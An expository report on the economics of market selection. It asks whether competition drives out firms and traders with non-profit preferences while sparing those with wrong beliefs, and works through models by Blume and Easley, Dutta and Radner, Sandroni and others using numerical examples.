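# Whether competitive markets eliminate agents with non-profit preferences but spare those with wrong beliefs

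## The claim that competition weeds out agents who do not maximise profit

Market selection is the process by which profits and losses shift wealth or market share between agents who behave differently. A profitable bakery can open a second shop, while one that keeps losing money closes. Since the late 1930s economists have used this process to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. The assumption looks false, because few managers could explain how to maximise profit and many also want other things. These economists argue that this hardly matters, because firms that do not maximise profit will not last.

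If the defence works, it applies well beyond the theory of the firm. An employer who pays more than she has to, or an owner who turns away customers he dislikes, gives up profit, so competition should drive both out of the market. People with wrong beliefs lose money too, yet markets seem to be full of them. This suggests the two-part proposition that competitive markets remove agents who knowingly give up profit for something else they value, but spare agents with wrong beliefs. Whether either part is true depends on how selection works, and the original argument was less rigorous than its reputation suggests.

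### Alchian, Enke and Friedman

The argument grew out of a dispute over surveys of firms. HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* recounts that studies by an Oxford research group and by the economist R. A. Lester found that many firms set prices by a routine based on their full costs, and that the job losses that theory predicted after a wage rise did not appear. In a paper that accompanied the Oxford results in 1939, Roy Harrod suggested that procedures that happen to give better results may replace the others, even if nobody can show that the better procedures are rational.

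Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm's survival depends on the profit it actually makes, regardless of its motives or how it came to make that profit. Under uncertainty, he argued, a manager could not even follow the instruction to "maximise profit", because each action has a range of possible outcomes. If one action has a higher average result but a wider spread than another, neither is "the maximum". Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, though no traveller planned anything. Similarly, when wages rise, an industry will shift towards less labour per unit of capital even if every businessman truthfully says that he ignores the rise when deciding how many people to employ, because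 firms that already used little labour now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving.

Alchian deliberately set a weak criterion for survival. A firm needs positive profits, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors, however badly they do: "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest". On his account, a generous firm that makes money is therefore safe as long as no competitor does much better. Alchian also warned against inferring skill from long survival. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair played until the winner of the first toss was back to even, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days.

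Stephen Enke closed that gap in 1951, at least for industries where firms compete actively. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote him as saying that only firms that have "almost or completely" optimised their position in such industries will earn the normal profit they need to survive, which is the return just sufficient to keep capital in the industry. The step from Alchian to Enke depends on changes in price. As successful firms expand and others copy them, the price falls until the best firms earn only the normal return, and any firm that does worse makes a loss. Doing better than one's rivals is then nearly the same as doing as well as possible. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, presents a similar model in which firms choose their output at random and never revise it, and the long-run survivors are those that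 happened to choose the profit-maximising level.

The claim depends on Enke's condition. Schaffer points out in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can improve its position relative to profit-maximising rivals by giving up some profit in a way that hurts them more than itself.

The best-known version of this claim is Milton Friedman's, from 1953. He argued that a business prospers and acquires the means to expand if its behaviour happens to agree with rational, informed profit maximisation. Any other business tends to lose resources and can survive only with resources from outside. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns, because the hypothesis summarises the conditions for survival. The point about outside resources may be the most important part of the argument when an owner wants something other than profit.

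### Two ways for a firm to disappear

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) separates two mechanisms in this argument. In one, a firm funds itself from retained earnings, the profit that it keeps and reinvests. Losses reduce those funds until the firm can no longer pay for its inputs. A profitable firm can also fall behind, since one that earns and reinvests 4% a year shrinks relative to one that earns and reinvests 6%.

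In the other mechanism, the money belongs to investors, who use profits to judge firms. A firm with poor returns cannot raise new capital and may lose the capital it has. This can happen much faster than a firm running out of its own funds. If all investors forecast correctly and care only about returns, they never fund such a firm. Blume and Easley find this version unsatisfying because no selection then takes place.

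Under the investor mechanism, a firm with an odd policy lasts as long as somebody is willing to back it, so its survival depends on what happens to its backers' wealth over time. This is true whether the backers share the owner's taste and knowingly accept a lower return, or share the owner's mistake and expect a return that never comes.

### Koopmans's objection

Tjalling Koopmans accepted, for the sake of argument, that selection penalises departures from profit maximisation, but he objected to how economists used this claim. In a 1957 passage that Blume and Easley quote, he wrote that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, "we should postulate that basis itself". He thought economists should model the selection process directly and derive profit maximisation in the circumstances where it follows.

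Assuming the end state of selection ignores how long selection takes, which types of firm were there at the start, and what happens to prices on the way. Israel Kirzner argued in 1962 that prices result from what firms do, including the irrational ones, so nobody can hold prices fixed while the wrong firms go bust. If capital flows to whichever firm is most profitable today, that firm's output rises, the price of its product falls, and a different policy may be the most profitable tomorrow. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who developed the evolutionary view, conceded in 1982 that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions. When Blume and Easley modelled the selection process, they concluded that Koopmans's concern was justified.

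I would be too quick, then, to infer from "this policy costs money" that the people who follow it will disappear.

 The inference needs a statement of who the rivals are, where the money comes from and how prices respond.

### A taste and a mistake that cost the same

A *non-profit preference* is one that an agent knowingly gives up profit to satisfy, such as generosity, dislike of a group or a desire to be large. A *wrong belief* is an inaccurate probability or estimate that guides the agent's choices. The two are hard to tell apart in a market.

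In a hypothetical workshop with one vacancy, every applicant would produce goods worth $200 a day. Applicants from one group will work for $150, while everyone else asks for $158. Gary Becker's model of discrimination has a similar wage gap. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that an employer in the model who avoids black workers pays more for white ones. An employer who cares only about profit and knows the facts hires from the cheaper group and makes $50 a day.

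A second employer dislikes the group and would pay up to $10 a day to avoid having one of its members in the workshop. He values hiring the group member at 200 − 150 − 10 = $40 a day and the other worker at 200 − 158 = $42, so he hires the other worker and makes $42. A third employer dislikes no one but wrongly thinks that members of the group produce only $190 a day. She expects to make 190 − 150 = $40 from the group member and $42 from the other worker, so she also hires the other worker and makes $42. At any pair of wages, both employers hire from the group only if its members' wage is more than $10 lower.

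The prejudiced employer and the mistaken employer each make $8 a day less profit than the first employer, so selection on profit alone affects them equally. *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination* (Charles and Guryan, 2006) attributes to Becker the prediction that competition drives prejudiced employers out of business. If competition does close the prejudiced employer's workshop, it closes the mistaken employer's workshop on the same day.

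Researchers who study hiring data face the same difficulty. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) draw curves joining the combinations of preference and belief that produce the same level of discrimination. They show that a researcher who ignores inaccurate beliefs will mistake them for preferences. Fewer than 7% of the empirical papers they reviewed considered such beliefs.

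So if markets do treat the two employers differently, the cause must be something other than the $8, and experience is an obvious candidate. If the wage gap widens to $12, both employers hire from the group. The mistaken employer expected $40 a day but gets $50, and after enough days she should change her mind. The prejudiced employer also gets $50 but dislikes the arrangement as much as before. At the original gap of $8, however, the mistaken employer never hires from the group, so she never sees the output that would correct her belief.

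The two employers also differ in their reasons to draw on outside money. If the prejudiced employer learns that his policy costs $8 a day, he may reply that it is worth $10 to him. He can cover the cost from a private fortune or look for backers who share his taste. The mistaken employer has no reason to keep paying once she understands what she is paying for. Both of these differences favour the survival of the taste over the survival of the mistake, the opposite of what the two-part proposition requires.

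The proposition is more plausible for new entrants. Competition can't eliminate a costly policy while every firm follows it. If employers all got their low opinion of the group from the same source, new firms will share that opinion and nobody will undercut the old ones. When only some people dislike the group, firms run by those who don't can undercut the rest. But this difference depends on how common each trait is. Where the dislike is widespread and employers have good information, competition spares the dislike instead of the mistaken belief.

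### What it means to survive

"Survive" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the same agent can survive in one sense but not in another. For Blume and Easley, a firm vanishes if its share of all capital tends to zero. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) count a firm as surviving if it never goes bankrupt, meaning its capital never reaches zero. One could also ask whether an agent's absolute wealth rises or falls.

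Suppose that a type of agent holds 10% of all wealth, and that its growth factor is 1% lower each period than everybody else's. The ratio of its wealth to the rest starts at 1/9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each period, so that after *t* periods its share is

0.1 × 0.99^*t* / (0.1 × 0.99^*t* + 0.9).

After 100 periods the share is about 3.9%, and after 500 it is 0.07%, so this type is vanishing by the first definition. Yet if everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a period, the type's own wealth grows by nearly 2% a period (1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197). It never comes close to bankruptcy, and is seven times richer after 100 periods and about 17,000 times richer after 500.

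The 1% in this example is 1% of the growth factor, which is about a third of the profit when the return is 3%. An agent who instead gives up 1% of its profit grows by 2.97% per period while others grow by 3%, and its share falls from 10% to only about 8.8% in 500 periods. Even the smallest sacrifice does reduce an agent's share, as is often claimed, but the decline can be far slower than such claims suggest.

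In this report, an agent vanishes if its share of wealth or consumption tends to zero, and survives otherwise. An agent's share determines its weight in setting prices and in bidding for anything scarce, such as land. But for a group that only wants to keep running its workshops in its own way, growing absolute wealth may be enough, even if its share tends to zero.

### What would settle each half

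The first half of the proposition is that markets remove agents with non-profit preferences. Evidence for it would be that, among agents with the same beliefs, technology and saving habits, the share held by those with such preferences tends to zero. Saving habits must be the same because a prejudiced owner who reinvests all his profits can outgrow an unprejudiced one who spends his. A competitive market in which agents with non-profit preferences hold a steady share would count against this half. This could happen, for instance, if their preferences change how rivals or partners treat them in a way that offsets the profit they give up. Survival on gifts is a harder case. If a rich patron covers a firm's losses, the firm may last for decades while the patron's share of wealth shrinks, so selection still operates, but on the patron rather than the firm.

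Testing the second half of the claim, that markets leave wrong beliefs in place, requires comparing agents who differ only in the accuracy of their beliefs. The claim holds if the mistaken agents' share of wealth stays above some positive level, and fails if it tends to zero. A few lucky survivors would prove little, as the example of the Parisian coin-tossers shows. Mistaken agents who stayed rich by learning the truth would not support the claim either, because their wrong beliefs would not have survived.

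Evidence for one half of the proposition can be evidence against the other. If a taste and a mistake of equal cost both drive their owners' shares to zero, the first half is true and the second is false, and if both persist, the reverse holds. The whole proposition is true only if the mistaken employer keeps her workshop in a market where the prejudiced one loses his, although both earn the same $42 a day.

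## Theorems on firms: when profit maximisers drive out the rest

Koopmans wanted economists to model selection itself. Sidney Winter began to do so in the 1960s, and he and Nelson later built on the same idea, that profit maximisers accumulate retained earnings fastest and so eventually dominate. Blume and Easley proved a version of this that holds only under many conditions.

### A market without lenders

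Their economy has workers, who own the inputs, and capitalists, who each own one firm. In every period a capitalist collects the firm's revenue, spends part of it on consumption and buys inputs with the rest. The firm turns those inputs into goods that it sells one period later. Nobody can borrow, and capitalists can invest only in their own firms. Each firm has a fixed rule for what to buy and make at given prices. The rule may maximise profit, or it may do anything else that the firm's cash and technology allow. The owner foresees what the rule will earn and decides how much to save.

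For an owner *k*, let β_*k* be the discount factor and R_*k* the marginal return, meaning the revenue that one more dollar of inputs brings in next period (1.05 if the return is 5%). To compare *k* with another owner *h*, take the ratio

(β_*k* × R_*k*) / (β_*h* × R_*h*)

in every period and multiply these ratios together as time passes. If the running product tends to zero, *k* vanishes: both *k*'s share of all retained earnings and *k*'s consumption tend to zero.

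The proof starts from an owner's choice between spending a dollar now and reinvesting it. Her marginal utility is the extra welfare from spending one more dollar. If she saves sensibly, her marginal utility today equals β × R × her marginal utility next period, because otherwise she would gain by saving a little more or a little less. Dividing this equation for *h* by the same equation for *k*, and repeating this for every period, shows that the ratio of *h*'s marginal utility to *k*'s is a constant times the running product. If the product tends to zero, so does the ratio. Workers supply the same inputs every period, so total output has a ceiling, and therefore so does *h*'s consumption. This keeps *h*'s marginal utility from falling to zero, so the ratio can tend to zero only if *k*'s marginal utility rises without limit, which means *k*'s consumption falls to zero.

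The condition does not depend on what an owner likes to consume within a period. Those tastes can affect how fast her consumption falls but not where it ends up, whereas the discount factor and the return enter the product again every period. Generosity therefore does not threaten an owner's survival if she gives away money she would otherwise have spent on herself, because she reinvests as much as before and earns the same return. It puts her at risk when it lowers the return on the money in the firm, as paying wages above the market rate does.

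The theorem applies regardless of why a firm follows its rule. If two owners are equally patient and have the same technology, and one of them maximises profit, the other vanishes if she keeps doing worse by some fixed proportion, however rarely. The prejudiced employer and the mistaken employer of the earlier example would both vanish, so in this economy the proposition is right that markets eliminate agents with non-profit preferences but wrong that they spare those with wrong beliefs.

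There are exceptions. An owner whose errors shrink fast enough doesn't vanish. If she falls short by 1% in the first year, a quarter of 1% in the second, a ninth of 1% in the third and so on, she loses only about 1.6% of her relative position in total. But her belief becomes practically correct, so this isn't a case of a wrong belief surviving. A firm that is the only producer of some good can't vanish either, whatever rule it follows, because the good's price would rise without limit as the firm's output fell.

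The theorem also assumes that owners, even those who run their firms badly, correctly forecast what their own rule will earn. This matters because an owner who overestimates her firm's return might save more or less than she otherwise would. The error makes no difference in the special case where welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, because she then reinvests the same fraction of revenue whatever she expects.

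### What patience can pay for

In that logarithmic case the fraction reinvested equals the discount factor, so the effect of patience is easy to calculate. Suppose one firm earns a 4% annual return and its owner has a discount factor of 0.97. She reinvests 97% of revenue, so her capital grows by a factor of 0.97 × 1.04 = 1.0088 a year. A second firm earns 5%, but its owner has a discount factor of 0.95, so his capital changes by a factor of 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975 a year. The less profitable firm therefore grows while the more profitable one shrinks. If they start with equal capital and returns stay constant, the first firm has about three times as much capital as the second after 100 years, and about 280 times as much after 500.

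The patient owner keeps pace with her rival as long as her gross return is at least 0.9975 / 0.97 = 1.0284, a profit of about 2.8%. She can therefore give up more than two fifths of the 5% profit that her rival makes, for any reason, without falling behind.

Patience protects owners with costly preferences only against less patient rivals, and a single profit maximiser with a discount factor of 0.97 is enough to remove that protection. Blume and Easley show that among profit maximisers with broadly similar long-run returns, the most patient survive. Once only those profit maximisers are left, an owner whose preference lowers returns loses everything in the long run. The preference would persist only if the owners who held it also tended to be more patient.

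An owner who enjoys having a large firm might save enough to outgrow more profitable firms. The theorem doesn't cover her, because its owners care only about consumption, while she has a reason to save beyond what the money will later buy. If she reinvests 99% of revenue at a return of only 3%, her capital grows by a factor of 1.0197 a year, faster than either firm above. Love of size can thus lower a firm's return and still raise its share. There is no obvious way for generosity to employees or dislike of a group to do the same.

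### Profit maximisers without efficiency

In the usual models of the long run, the outcome is also efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. Prices move as capital shifts between firms, and they can keep moving forever.

One of Blume and Easley's examples has one input and two goods, which I will call bread and butter. From each unit of input, one firm makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, while the other makes 1 unit of butter and almost no bread. Both always maximise profit. Consumers want the two goods together, so a glut of one makes it nearly worthless. In the version where this need is strong, an efficient economy gives the bread firm about 53% of the capital. If it starts with 60%, the model's equation gives it 40% in the next period, then 81%, then 33%. When the firm makes too much bread, the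 price of bread falls and the firm's share of capital shrinks. The resulting shortage raises the price, so the firm's share grows and it makes too much again. When the need to combine the goods is weaker, the shares settle at the efficient level.

Here each owner can invest only in their own firm, so foreseeing the slump doesn't help. With a capital market, investors who saw it coming would move their money out of bread in time.

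In a larger example, inefficient firms can even win. The firms are a bread specialist, a butter specialist and two others that make more mixed baskets. One of the mixed firms gets 0.3 units of bread and 0.7 of butter from a unit of input. Splitting that unit between the specialists, with 26% going to the bread specialist, would yield 0.3 of bread and 0.76 of butter. The specialists can outproduce the other mixed firm in the same way. Yet when consumers' need for both goods is strong enough, both specialists vanish and only the mixed firms remain.

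This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither specialist earns more than the mixed firms in every period. The mixed firm that leans towards bread does better than the bread specialist whenever butter costs more than twice as much as bread, and fluctuating prices can make such periods recur. A merger of the two specialists would drive out both mixed firms. Without a merger, an owner attached to mixed production for its own sake would outlast profit-maximising specialists. When Blume and Easley added a bread specialist to an economy of the two mixed firms, the specialist also lost its capital, even if it began with a third of the total.

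Nelson and Winter also emphasised that firms experiment and copy each other. Doing so could turn every firm into a profit maximiser, but the bread and butter firms already maximise profit and their cycle still continues.

### Investors who back the wrong firms

When firms rely on outside money, their survival depends on whether their backers stay rich. Blume and Easley give an example in which an investor who forecasts wrongly keeps a wasteful firm going indefinitely.

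Blume and Easley take the bread and butter economy and add a wasteful technology that yields only 80% of what the butter firm yields. There are two equally patient investors with logarithmic welfare. The mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of his savings into bread and 12.5% into the wasteful technology. The other investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody forecast correctly. At those prices bread and butter are equally good investments, so she has no reason to prefer any particular split. Blume and Easley give her a rule that produces the efficient split when she owns all the wealth, and some other split when she doesn't.

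Suppose she owns 90% of the wealth. Under the rule, she puts about 24% of her savings into bread and the rest into butter. Bread is so scarce that its price rises sharply. The mistaken investor, with most of his money in bread, earns more than three times her return despite his waste, and his share of wealth rises from 10% to 27% in one period. She never drives him out unless she starts with well over 99% of the wealth. In the long run, his share fluctuates between about 29% and 62%, and he keeps putting an eighth of his savings into the wasteful technology.

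This example gives some support to the second half of the proposition, since a wrong belief survives in a competitive market. The support is limited because the better-informed investor is also mistaken, as her forecasts would be right only if everyone shared them. Blume and Easley also chose her investment rule, and they note that under other rules of the same general form she ends up with everything. The example proves that wrong beliefs can survive, but not how often they do.

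The example counts equally against the first half of the claim, that markets eliminate agents with non-profit preferences. The wasteful technology could belong to an old family firm, and the second investor could know exactly how poor it is but still put an eighth of his savings into it out of loyalty. If he makes the same investments as before, his wealth follows exactly the same path. He survives despite his loyalty, as he did despite his mistake, because the rest of his money happens to be well invested.

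The result changes if one investor forecasts correctly whatever the others do. With logarithmic welfare and equal patience, a mistaken investor who backs only firms that fail to maximise profit then vanishes, and those firms lose their funding. But some mistaken investors still keep their wealth. An investor who underrates every firm except one good one, for example, puts all his money into that firm, so his error costs him nothing.

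Blume and Easley doubt that anyone could forecast so well. If the mistaken investor moved all his money from one firm to another every thirteenth period, the correct investor would have to predict each move and shift her own money to offset it. I agree that this is a lot to expect of anyone in a large market.

### Paying out too much to last

The models above are all deterministic. Dutta and Radner added randomness and found that a firm run to maximise profit is certain to fail.

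In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm holds a stock of capital that rises and falls with random earnings, and it goes bankrupt when the stock reaches zero. The entrepreneur decides how much to pay out and when. Profit means the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the market interest rate. They rejected discounted earnings as the measure of profit because an entrepreneur who maximised them would never pay anything out, and investors would get no return.

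The best policy by this measure is to pay out nothing while the firm's reserve is below a certain level, the barrier, and to pay out everything above it. Each extra dollar kept in the firm lowers the risk of bankruptcy by less than the one before, and at the barrier a dollar is worth as much to the owner paid out as kept. Because the reserve can never grow beyond the barrier, a long enough run of losses eventually uses it up, and the expected time until this happens is finite.

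The time to failure depends on how much a firm's earnings vary. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the interest rate is 5%. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, the barrier is about $36 million, and a firm that starts with a full reserve lasts about 620 years on average. If the standard deviation is $20 million, the barrier rises to about $84 million and the average life falls to about 120 years. The firm is certain to fail in both cases, but for a steady business the theorem implies little about any period that an investor would care about.

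Now let the steadier firm, again starting with $36 million, pay out a flat $8 million a year instead. With mean earnings *m*, payout *w*, variance *s* and starting reserve *y*, its chance of never going bankrupt is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y* / *s*),

provided that *m* is larger than *w*. Here that comes to 76%. The reserve tends to grow by $2 million a year, so a firm that gets through its early years becomes harder and harder to ruin. The price of this safety is that the payouts are worth about $139 million at the start, against $200 million under the profit-maximising policy.

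Dutta and Radner conclude that investors would fund such a firm if its business is better than that of the marginal firm, the one that only just attracts money. Investors need only the market return, so the entrepreneur can use the surplus to build up reserves. In the example, investors who could only break even elsewhere would accept the flat payout if setting up the firm cost less than about $100 million, in addition to the reserve. If rivals could copy the most productive firm at once and in unlimited numbers, the surplus would disappear and only profit maximisers would get funding. Any delay in copying would leave some room for firms that don't maximise profit.

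Even if new firms keep entering, the profit maximisers' share of all firms tends to zero. If one maximiser starts up every year and lasts 620 years on average, the number of maximisers levels off at about 620. If one firm with the flat payout also starts up every year, each year adds an average of 0.76 firms that never fail, so the number of flat-payout firms grows without limit. But it takes about 800 years for the firms that never fail to number 620.

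This result is compatible with Blume and Easley's theorem, although it looks like the reverse, because Dutta and Radner count firms rather than measuring their owners' wealth. A profit-maximising firm can fail without its owners being eliminated, since they have already received their payouts and may be richer than the owners of a firm that never fails. Dutta and Radner also mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate the population while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

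Their result depends on bankruptcy being final. A firm can survive if investors refinance it every time it fails. Dutta and Radner argue that if each rescue costs more than the last, investors will eventually prefer to scrap the firm. They also leave out takeovers, which could stop firms from keeping large reserves, because a raider has good reason to buy a firm that holds more cash than it needs.

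The model does show that a wish to keep the firm going, which is a non-profit preference, can make a firm last longer. Other preferences don't have this effect. If the flat-payout firm spends $1 million a year on above-market wages, its mean earnings fall to $9 million and its chance of lasting for ever drops from 76% to 51%. But if the owner also cuts the payout to $7 million, the chance returns to 76%, because earnings and payouts enter the formula only as a difference. So a preference doesn't make the firm more fragile if the owner covers its cost out of what she and her backers would have taken home.

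### Hoarding in the laboratory

People in charge of a firm like this don't always find the profit-maximising payout. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, gave each subject a cash account that moved up and down at random, slightly more often up than down. At the start of each period, the subject set a threshold, and the computer paid out any cash above it. An account that hit zero stayed there until the period ended. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash left in the account disappeared. Subjects earned money only from the payouts, and were told so repeatedly in the instructions.

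The account began with 40 units, and the threshold that maximised expected earnings was 7. In one treatment, a firm using that threshold usually survived to the end of the period, and subjects moved decisively towards it. In another, such a firm survived only 15% of the time, and subjects still kept far too much cash in the account after 40 periods.

The *Supplement to "Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment"* (2014) describes further sessions that Oprea ran with other settings. In one set, the best threshold was 10.84, and a firm that used it survived a third of the time. Eleven subjects ran one account each. Another 23 ran four at once, so they got four times the feedback and had about an 80% chance that at least one account would survive. By the last five of the 50 periods, the median thresholds were 24.5 with one account and 23 with four, more than twice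 the best level. Another 130 subjects could change their threshold at any time during a period. Those whose firms had an 88% chance of surviving at the best threshold ended up near it, while those whose firms had about a one-in-three chance stayed well above it.

Risk aversion can't explain the hoarding. A run of losses or the end of the period can wipe out cash left in the account, while money already withdrawn is safe. A risk-averse subject would therefore set a threshold below 7, and an extremely risk-averse one would withdraw all 40 units at once and let the firm go bankrupt. Oprea concludes that subjects wrongly equate the firm's survival with earnings.

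If that is right, the hoarders have a wrong belief that costs them money but keeps their firms alive. A researcher who later surveyed the surviving firms would find hoarders overrepresented, and might well conclude that hoarding is profitable. The survey would also find owners who simply hate to see a firm go under. I don't see how to distinguish the two groups from the thresholds alone. The four-account sessions are slight evidence against hatred of failure as the explanation, because losing one account out of four should hurt less than losing the only one.

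Participants in these sessions did not compete with each other, so the results show how people choose but not what a market would do to them. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, had earlier run 3,800 contests in which competing firms in an overcrowded market had to decide when to leave. The inefficient firm tended to leave first, at about the time theory predicted.

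## Theorems on traders: why wrong beliefs lose money in complete markets

A firm funded by outside investors lasts only while those investors stay rich, so whether wrong beliefs survive depends on what happens to the investors who hold them. In 1964 P. H. Cootner argued that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more and more weight in prices. Blume and Easley (2008) quote him in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* and remark that nobody investigated this argument formally for decades.

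Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied complete markets, where traders can buy claims on every possible future event. He proved that if all traders are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, then everyone who survives has correct beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies. They showed that a trader's survival depends only on her discount factor and beliefs, not on her attitude to risk, as long as total consumption in the economy has a ceiling.

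### Betting on a coin

Suppose two traders bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One knows the chance of heads is 0.5, while the other is certain it is 0.6 and never changes his mind. They are equally patient, and both have logarithmic utility over consumption. They therefore save the same fraction of their wealth, and each splits the savings between claims on heads and claims on tails in proportion to the probabilities he or she assigns to them.

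A claim on heads or tails pays $1 if the coin lands that way, and its price is the average of the probabilities the traders assign to that outcome, weighted by wealth. If the two traders start equally rich, a claim on heads costs 55 cents. Its expected payout is 50 cents, but the mistaken trader thinks it is 60 cents, so he buys more of the claim than his rival does.

His share of all wealth rises from 50% to 54.5% if the coin lands heads and falls to 44.4% if it lands tails. After one of each, he has 49%. Heads always multiplies the ratio of his wealth to the accurate trader's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, so after 100 tosses with 50 heads the ratio is 0.96^50, or about 13% of its starting value. He then owns about 11% of all wealth, and a claim on heads costs just over 51 cents.

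Luck can hide this decline for a while. The mistaken trader has about a 14% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, which requires at least 56 heads. Being ahead after 1,000 tosses requires at least 551 heads, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand. The average of the ratio over all possible sequences never falls, because 1.2 and 0.8 average to 1. A few very lucky sequences keep the average up, while he loses nearly everything in the rest.

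The logarithm of the ratio does fall on average, by

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

per toss. This number is the relative entropy between the truth and his belief. It shrinks quickly as the belief improves. A trader who believes in 0.55 has half the error but only a quarter of the relative entropy, and typically keeps about 61% of his relative wealth after 100 tosses. At the other extreme, a trader who is certain of heads loses everything at the first tails.

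### The survival index

The general proof resembles the one for firms, with the accuracy of a trader's beliefs in place of the return on a firm's capital. Let β_*i* be trader *i*'s discount factor, and let p_*i* be the probability that she gives at the start to everything that then happens up to date *t*. She can buy a claim that pays one unit of consumption at date *t* if exactly this history occurs. She keeps buying until β_*i*^*t* × p_*i* × her marginal utility after that history is a fixed multiple of the price. Every other trader does the same at the same price. Dividing the condition for *i* by the condition for another trader *j* removes the price:

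(marginal utility of *i*) / (marginal utility of *j*) = constant × (β_*j* / β_*i*)^*t* × (p_*j* / p_*i*).

As in the proof for firms, the ceiling on total consumption ensures that *i* vanishes if the right-hand side grows without limit.

When events are independent draws with fixed probabilities, like coin tosses, the law of large numbers determines what the right-hand side does. Its logarithm grows on average by *s_j* − *s_i* per period, where each trader's survival index is

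*s* = ln β − (relative entropy between the truth and the trader's belief).

A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes with probability one.

Attitudes to risk don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't change who vanishes, but they do change how fast, as Massari (2017) points out in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*. Economists often measure risk aversion by a coefficient γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. Logarithmic welfare corresponds to γ = 1. If both coin traders had γ = 4, they would make smaller bets, and after 50 heads in 100 tosses the mistaken trader's relative consumption would fall to 60% of its starting level instead of 13%.

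The result also depends on traders choosing how much to save. In 1992, Blume and Easley studied traders who all followed the same savings rule. According to Sandroni's summary, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their next-period outcomes end up with all the wealth, and if nobody does so, the winners need not be the best forecasters. Accurate traders could therefore lose to inaccurate ones because of their attitude to risk. This cannot happen in an economy with a ceiling on consumption if traders adjust their saving to their own investments.

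Blume and Easley explain that the mistaken trader willingly sells his consumption in futures he thinks impossible. Someone certain that the probability of heads is 0.6 expects about 60% of tosses to be heads in the long run. He sees practically no chance of a long sequence with 50% heads, so he trades away his consumption in that case for more consumption in others. The accurate trader takes the other side and gains, because the sequence that occurs has 50% heads.

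### No better than the best trader

Because the index compares traders with each other, a trader with a wrong belief is in danger only if another trader has a more accurate one. If one trader believes the probability of heads is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.7, their relative entropies are 0.020 and 0.087. The first trader ends up with all the wealth, and the price of a claim on heads settles permanently at 60 cents. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, conclude that the market can be no better informed than its fittest trader. The same principle applies in Alchian's race, where the fastest runner wins even if the whole field is slow.

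Two traders with wrong beliefs can also both survive if their beliefs are equally bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but one trader thinks the probability of heads is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.4. Each heads multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and each tails divides it by 1.5. Ten more heads than tails, which is not unusual in 100 tosses, multiplies the ratio by about 58. Over time the ratio becomes very large and very small again and again, so each trader owns nearly everything at some times, and the price keeps moving between close to 40 cents and close to 60 cents forever.

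Massari shows that copying whoever is ahead leads a newcomer to this market to ruin, even if trading costs nothing. The newcomer always switches too late, because the new leader has to overtake the old one first. In the coin market, the toss that changes the lead multiplies the new leader's wealth in proportion to 0.6 and the newcomer's in proportion to 0.4, so the newcomer loses a third of his wealth relative to the new leader each time.

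### What patience can make up for

A mistaken trader can survive against an accurate one if he is patient enough. Suppose the trader who believes the probability of heads is 0.6 has a discount factor of 0.97, and the accurate trader has one of 0.95. The mistaken trader's greater patience gains him ln(0.97/0.95) ≈ 0.0208 per period, slightly more than the 0.0204 his error costs him. He therefore ends up with all the wealth, and the price of a claim on heads converges to 60 cents although it is worth 50.

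His advantage is only about 0.0004 per toss. Random runs of heads and tails typically outweigh it for more than 200,000 tosses, so nobody could tell from a century of daily tosses who was going to win. But he vanishes if his discount factor is below about 0.9696. Even at 0.97, he vanishes if a third trader has the correct belief and the same discount factor.

This is only limited support for the idea that markets leave wrong beliefs in place. The error costs as much as before, but patience offsets the loss, as it could offset a less profitable firm's lower profits.

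### Traders who learn

The stubborn trader is an extreme case, since most people would doubt that the chance was 0.6 after enough tosses. A Bayesian trader starts with a *prior*, a set of weights on the hypotheses she considers possible, and shifts weight towards those that predicted the tosses better.

Suppose she starts with equal weight on 0.5 and 0.6. The probability she assigns to any sequence is the average of the probabilities under the two hypotheses, so it is at least half of what the accurate trader assigns. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, her wealth relative to his therefore never falls below half its starting level. She survives, and her weight on the wrong value, 0.6, tends to zero.

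A more open-minded trader also loses money. At first she considers every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. After a single heads she puts the chance of another at two thirds, and she loses money on such forecasts until she has enough data to do better. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, her estimate is exactly right, but her relative wealth has fallen to about 12% of its starting level, slightly less than the stubborn trader has left. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, she still has about 1.3%, while he has less than one part in 10^88.

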